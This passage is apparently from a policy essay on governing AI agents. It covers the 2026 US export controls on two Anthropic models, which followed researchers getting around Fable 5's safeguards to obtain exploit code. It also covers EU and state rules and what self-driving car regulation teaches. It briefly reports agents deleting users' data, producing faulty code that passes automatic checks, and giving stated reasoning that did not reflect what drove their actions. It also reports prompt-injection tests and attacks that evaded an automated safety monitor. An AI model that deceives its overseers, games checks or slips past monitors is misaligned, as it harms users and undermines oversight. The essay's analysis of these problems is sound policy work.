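The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would do little about that. It would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after receiving a report of a serious incident, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*. Congress would learn more about the worst cases, but the nine-second deletion would still go unreported.

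### The June order and the export controls

American officials intervened before or just after the release of AI systems because of concerns about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an earlier version of Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

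Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer helps the government choose. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks.

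Ten days later the government placed binding restrictions on two AI models. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Mythos 5 was for selected partners, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, was for everyone else. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

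The controls lasted 18 days. The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the remaining controls on Fable 5 on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.

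Anthropic disputes that the discovery was dangerous. In its own tests, every other model, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the government took a product away from all its users over an ability they could get from other models. The remedy also made things worse for people using coding agents, because the new filter blocks harmless programming requests more often and passes them to an older model.

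### Is it a licensing system?

The next major release was GPT-5.6 from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The government reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues that the order and the export controls together amount to licensing. He made the full argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In his account, no single step created a licence, but developers now know what can happen to a company that releases a model without the government's approval. In October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s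 New De Facto AI*, published by the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) added that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers or who may see it. The licensing argument also has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and treats the two June episodes as confirmation.

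"Licensing" fairly describes what the few companies at the frontier must now expect. The administration can cite the order's wording in response, and OpenAI did agree to the delay. The export controls were also temporary and applied to one company. But agreement means less when companies know the consequences of refusing. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

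This licensing is unusual, though, because the tests are classified and the framework is secret. A licence applicant can normally read the conditions and appeal against a refusal. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could use the same power to favour a friendly company or punish a critic. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model only with public disclosure and court review.

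None of this does much about everyday agent failures. The order's tests measure how well a model can hack, and a model could pass them all and still delete the wrong folder. The order also covers only model developers. A company doesn't need permission to build an agent on a model already on sale, or to connect that agent to its accounts.

Export controls can affect builders and operators, but for a different reason. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns clients that a company with a controlled model inside its internal tools or agents may have to stop foreign staff and affiliates from reaching it, even indirectly. This duty concerns who uses the agent and doesn't require the company to check what the agent might do.

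### Europe's delayed duties

The EU AI Act comes closer to regulating the agent itself. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit, the provider (usually the builder) must manage risks, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The operator must assign competent people to supervise the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents to the provider. Failures the operator sees would then reach the provider, which can fix them.

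These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. They will now apply from December 2027 for uses like hiring and credit, and from August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Companies are already building agents into hiring and lending before the duties take effect.

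Even after the duties take effect, they will depend on what an agent is used for. An agent that rejects job applicants will be covered, while one that edits a database or a television programme generally will not. The Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but that duty concerns large-scale harm. It requires little from those who build or operate routine business agents beyond some transparency and staff training.

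### Could Washington override the states?

California and New York wrote the main American reporting rules, and the federal government has spent a year trying to limit what states can do. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed a statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

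No court had settled the matter by late November, but the pressure may have had some effect. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law based on notices to consumers. The privacy group complained that the new law dropped many of the safety and testing requirements. Colorado's legislature had already been reconsidering the 2024 law, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

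Congress could override state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also included federal duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, such as public safety plans, and fines of up to $1 million a day. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads an AI safety group, objected that it would turn the current minimum into a maximum.

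Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place state rules for companies that deploy or use AI, as well as generally applicable law. On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

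The difference would matter if, for example, California wanted a report on every agent that destroys a customer's data. Under the bill's original wording, the state probably could not require these reports from developers. It could still require them from the companies that build or run agents, as long as courts did not count those companies as developers too. Under Trahan's version, it could probably require reports from all of them. Neither version would itself require anyone to report such failures.

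The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will then control the House. They will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, Londono (2026) sees this as a reason to expect a light-touch compromise. But an administration that has tried for a year to override strict state laws may be unwilling to sign a bill that protects them. The state laws would then stay in force, and the lawsuits against them would continue.

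## How far does the record of cars carry over to AI agents?

Automated cars and AI agents both came into use before their rules were settled, but they may fail in different ways and need different remedies. The comparison is strongest on human supervision, because experiments have found much the same inattention in people supervising agents as investigators found in Tesla drivers. It is weakest on withdrawing unsafe systems, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

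### The published arguments

The most developed comparison concerns liability. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, starts from Britain's vehicle laws, which move responsibility away from the person in the car once the car drives itself. The brief argues that liability should shift towards developers as autonomy rises, because people should answer for harm they can prevent, and users become less able to prevent it as a system does more on its own. It proposes five levels of autonomy for agents, with users mostly liable at the lowest two and developers bearing more of the liability at the highest.

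The premises fit agents well, but the levels are harder to apply. A Level 2 car stays at Level 2 until its maker changes it, whereas a programmer can press two keys to switch Claude Code from asking about each command to running without asking. A court would have to establish which mode was on when the harm occurred. The brief also puts everyone except the user into one "developer" category, so it doesn't settle how to divide a loss between the company that trained the model and the company that let it delete files.

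Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, made an earlier and more technical argument in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She wrote that driving software and chatbots work on the same principles, so the failures of one are a warning about the other. Her argument gives reason to expect surprising mistakes from agents, but little guidance on which institutions could deal with them.

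*Relational Archetypes* (Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2026) considers how a system affects people other than its user. A robotaxi assists its passenger while competing with a taxi driver, and a coding agent can assist a senior engineer while competing with junior ones. The paper also points out that designers make automated cars cautious because the cars cannot fully understand the people around them. Builders of agents have a reason to make them less cautious, since users tend to switch off an agent's questions when it asks too many.

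The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, draws the opposite lesson from the failure of the 2017 vehicle bills. Its *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that the status quo may be as risky as moving ahead. This is a strong argument for cars, because human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. For agents, it depends on the job. People might die if an agent that helps doctors find tumours is delayed, but not if the agent only renumbers pages.

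Other writers reject the comparison or limit it. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Anton Leicht argues against judging AI by whether it does less harm than the technology it replaces. He says that test works for self-driving cars because they resemble human-driven ones, but fails for a technology that does new things. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) excludes self-driving cars from its scheme. It describes frontier AI as quickly improving software that people can copy without limit and use for a vast range of purposes.

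AI agents have a wider range of uses than automated cars. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents by their autonomy, their effect on the world, the complexity of their goals and their generality. A Waymo has high autonomy but little generality, since it can act alone for hours but only drives. A regulator can list most of what a car must do in traffic, as American officials did in 2016, but could not write such a list for an agent that might edit a film and then pay invoices.

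### Harm that nobody notices

Many AI agent failures are harder to notice than a car crash, which leaves a damaged car and often a witness. A wiped database is almost as obvious as a crash, but Interface points out that harm from agents may also be intangible, may show up only across many people, or may go unrecognised because the victim does not know an agent was involved.

Faulty code is a good example. In one experiment, described below, an agent wrote a function to total a gym member's charges. The function was wrong, but it passed every automatic check that came with the task. A gym using such code could overcharge members for months before anyone complained.

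A software fault can be present in every Waymo at once, but each car endangers only the people near it. A popular agent can repeat the same small mistake in thousands of firms on the same day. Each firm sees only a minor loss and has little reason to investigate. A reporting rule modelled on crash reporting would miss this kind of harm, just as NHTSA's order misses robotaxis that pass school buses without hitting anyone.

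### Failures per task, per action or per hour

Road safety researchers measure crashes per mile driven. AI agents have no agreed unit, and the choice of unit can reverse a comparison, for example when a company replaces an agent that does short jobs with one that does longer jobs.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Actions | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Hours of work | 1,000 | 10,000 |
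| Serious failures | 20 | 100 |
| Failures per 1,000 tasks | 2 | 10 |
| Failures per 100,000 actions | 20 | 5 |
| Failures per 1,000 hours | 20 | 10 |

The newer agent is five times worse than the older one per task, four times better per action and twice as good per hour. All three figures are correct, so the company could advertise whichever it liked, just as Tesla chose its own definition of a crash.

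Some miles are riskier than others, but the risk of actions varies far more, because reading a file and deleting a database each count as one action. It would be better to measure a particular failure against the number of opportunities for it. A regulator could count how many of every thousand deletions by an agent removed something the user wanted to keep, just as one can count violations per hundred stopped school buses.

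Companies already hold the raw usage data. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. But its safety figures are easy to misread, because their denominator includes only sessions that its safety system had already flagged. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions in which people approved commands, and in 2.4 percent of those in which an automated check did. These percentages do not show how often ordinary sessions go wrong.

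AI agents also lack a human benchmark. Police records made it possible to compare Waymo with human drivers, but no public body counts how many files office workers delete by mistake.

### Taking a model out of use

A recall works because the carmaker knows which cars are affected and can find their owners. A hosted model is easier to reach because it runs on computers that the developer controls. The developer can change it or switch it off for everyone at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026. No old copies would stay in use, whereas some Teslas still had the old software after the Autopilot recall. An agent's builder can also remove a single ability, such as deleting files, much as California barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep driving on city streets.

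Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download them, run the model privately and build an agent on it. The developer can release a safer version, but it doesn't know who has the old one and can't make them delete it. A regulator could still act against a company that sells a faulty agent built on such a model, but it could do very little about private copies.

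### Inquiries that outlast the product

NHTSA took 28 months to go from opening its second Autopilot investigation to a recall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out two months apart in early 2026, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. At that rate, 14 new models would come out during a 28-month investigation.

The models are also changing faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate is plausible. At twice the old rate, 28 months would bring as much progress as 56 months did before. METR attributes most of the speed-up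 to AI itself, whereas robotaxis do not help design their successors.

Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is much harder to see in publicly available models alone. An inquiry that starts when a model is released may therefore already be behind.

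An inquiry can still be useful when the software changes quickly. Tesla updated its software repeatedly while NHTSA was investigating, and the problem of inattentive drivers persisted. An inquiry into how an agent asks for permission could likewise stay useful through several generations of models, because the people answering its requests change much more slowly than the models do.

### Do people supervise agents better than cars?

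Someone approving an agent's commands has a large advantage over a driver using Autopilot, because the agent waits for an answer. Yet the evidence suggests that approval often doesn't work much better, which implies that drivers didn't fail only because they had too little time to react.

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands overall, with a rate of about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

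The testers were not risking their own files, so programmers working on their own projects may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. People approve 97 percent of requests in ordinary use, but this is weaker evidence of inattention because most commands are harmless.

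Academic research has found something similar. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden fault. The code passed the automatic checks, which the participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

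Participants caught half of the hidden faults when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before. When the agent had completed one task correctly since its visible failure, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is no more than a hint, but it fits what happens to drivers after many uneventful trips. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but experience with agents made no measurable difference.

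Some users avoid supervision altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, which the product offers as a setting.

Showing people more information has not solved the problem. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped or gave up on the agent's displayed reasoning because it took too much time or attention.

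Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's "irony of automation" to agents. They argue that supervising an agent weakens the skills and attention that supervision requires. Their remedies include rotating reviewers, having them regularly work without AI, and planting errors to test whether they notice. They reject the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, on the grounds that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions.

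People may be able to learn more than that reply suggests. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28 percent of hidden faults in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out, though practice may explain part of the gain. In ordinary work, people rarely get a list of the errors they missed, so companies would have to provide that feedback.

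People also seem to think harder about one substantial decision than about the latest in a long series of small ones. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its requests to run a command, though some of those rejections will be about taste rather than danger.

Anthropic made its automated check the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. This moves the product away from the Level 2 arrangement, because the company's software now does much of the watching. By Interface's reasoning, more of the responsibility should also move to the company. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the user remains the backup where a mistake would do the most harm.

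### What cars had already

Automated cars arrived in an industry with a safety agency, compulsory insurance in nearly every state and a century of crash records. The NTSB already investigated transport accidents and could demand evidence. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes part of the dramatic improvement in air safety to the lessons the NTSB draws from each crash.

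The closest equivalent to a crash investigation for AI agents is voluntary. METR has published a brief independent investigation of how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But METR cannot compel a company to hand over its records. In its assessment of Anthropic, it had the right to disclose that the company had made redactions, but not to publish what they covered.

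Cars also had insurers, whose claims records later helped researchers check Waymo's safety. Interface proposes insurance for agents on the British model, in which the insurer pays the victim first. But to price the risk, an insurer needs both claims data and a measure of how much agents are used.

### Where agents are easier to govern

Agents have a clear advantage over cars in record-keeping. An agent acts through software, so its builder can log every command and result in order. But someone still has to require the builder to keep the log and show it to investigators. The log will be better evidence of what the agent did than of why it did it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which an agent's stated reasoning did not reflect what drove its actions.

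Agents also take much less time and effort to test than cars. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm hired by Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions hidden in material the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models using the automated check. By the formula RAND applied to road deaths, 720 independent trials without a failure would put the true failure rate below about 0.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. The result is less certain than that because the trials repeated the same scenarios, but it did not require 275 million miles of driving. Competing agents can also be given the same test, whereas nobody can put Waymo and Tesla through identical traffic. When the firm gave its test to a rival OpenAI product, 5.8 percent of attacks succeeded.

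Outsiders can check a repair just as quickly. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, showed Anthropic attacks that its automated check had missed. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it also let through about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Apollo found these new misses during a two-week pilot, whereas NHTSA took almost a year to question Waymo's school-bus fix.

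Such tests have limits. Anthropic commissioned them and published the results, and the attacks were artificial. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities it tracks are becoming harder to measure as models improve.

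### Which lessons survive

The lesson about attention carries over almost unchanged. A company cannot treat a person's approval as a safeguard just because the person could have said no. It has to measure how often people catch dangerous actions, which is easier with agents than with cars because a tester can insert a fake dangerous action that does no harm.

It also makes sense to decide early who is responsible for harm caused by agents. A legislature could specify who pays when an agent deletes a database, as Germany did for harm caused by driverless cars. It would have to divide responsibility among more parties than it would for cars, and could reasonably start by considering how much control each party had over the action.

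Crash reporting needs more adaptation for AI agents. A duty to report could cover losses that the operator can see, such as permanently lost data, as long as companies also disclose how much their agents are used. Regular checks of finished work would still be needed to find hidden faults in code or accounts, which these reports would miss.

The American practice of selling cars first and recalling them later is the hardest part of the record to apply to AI agents. It works tolerably well for a hosted model, which the developer can correct within days if someone notices the fault. But a developer cannot take back a model with downloadable weights, so any decision about whether it is safe enough has to come before release.
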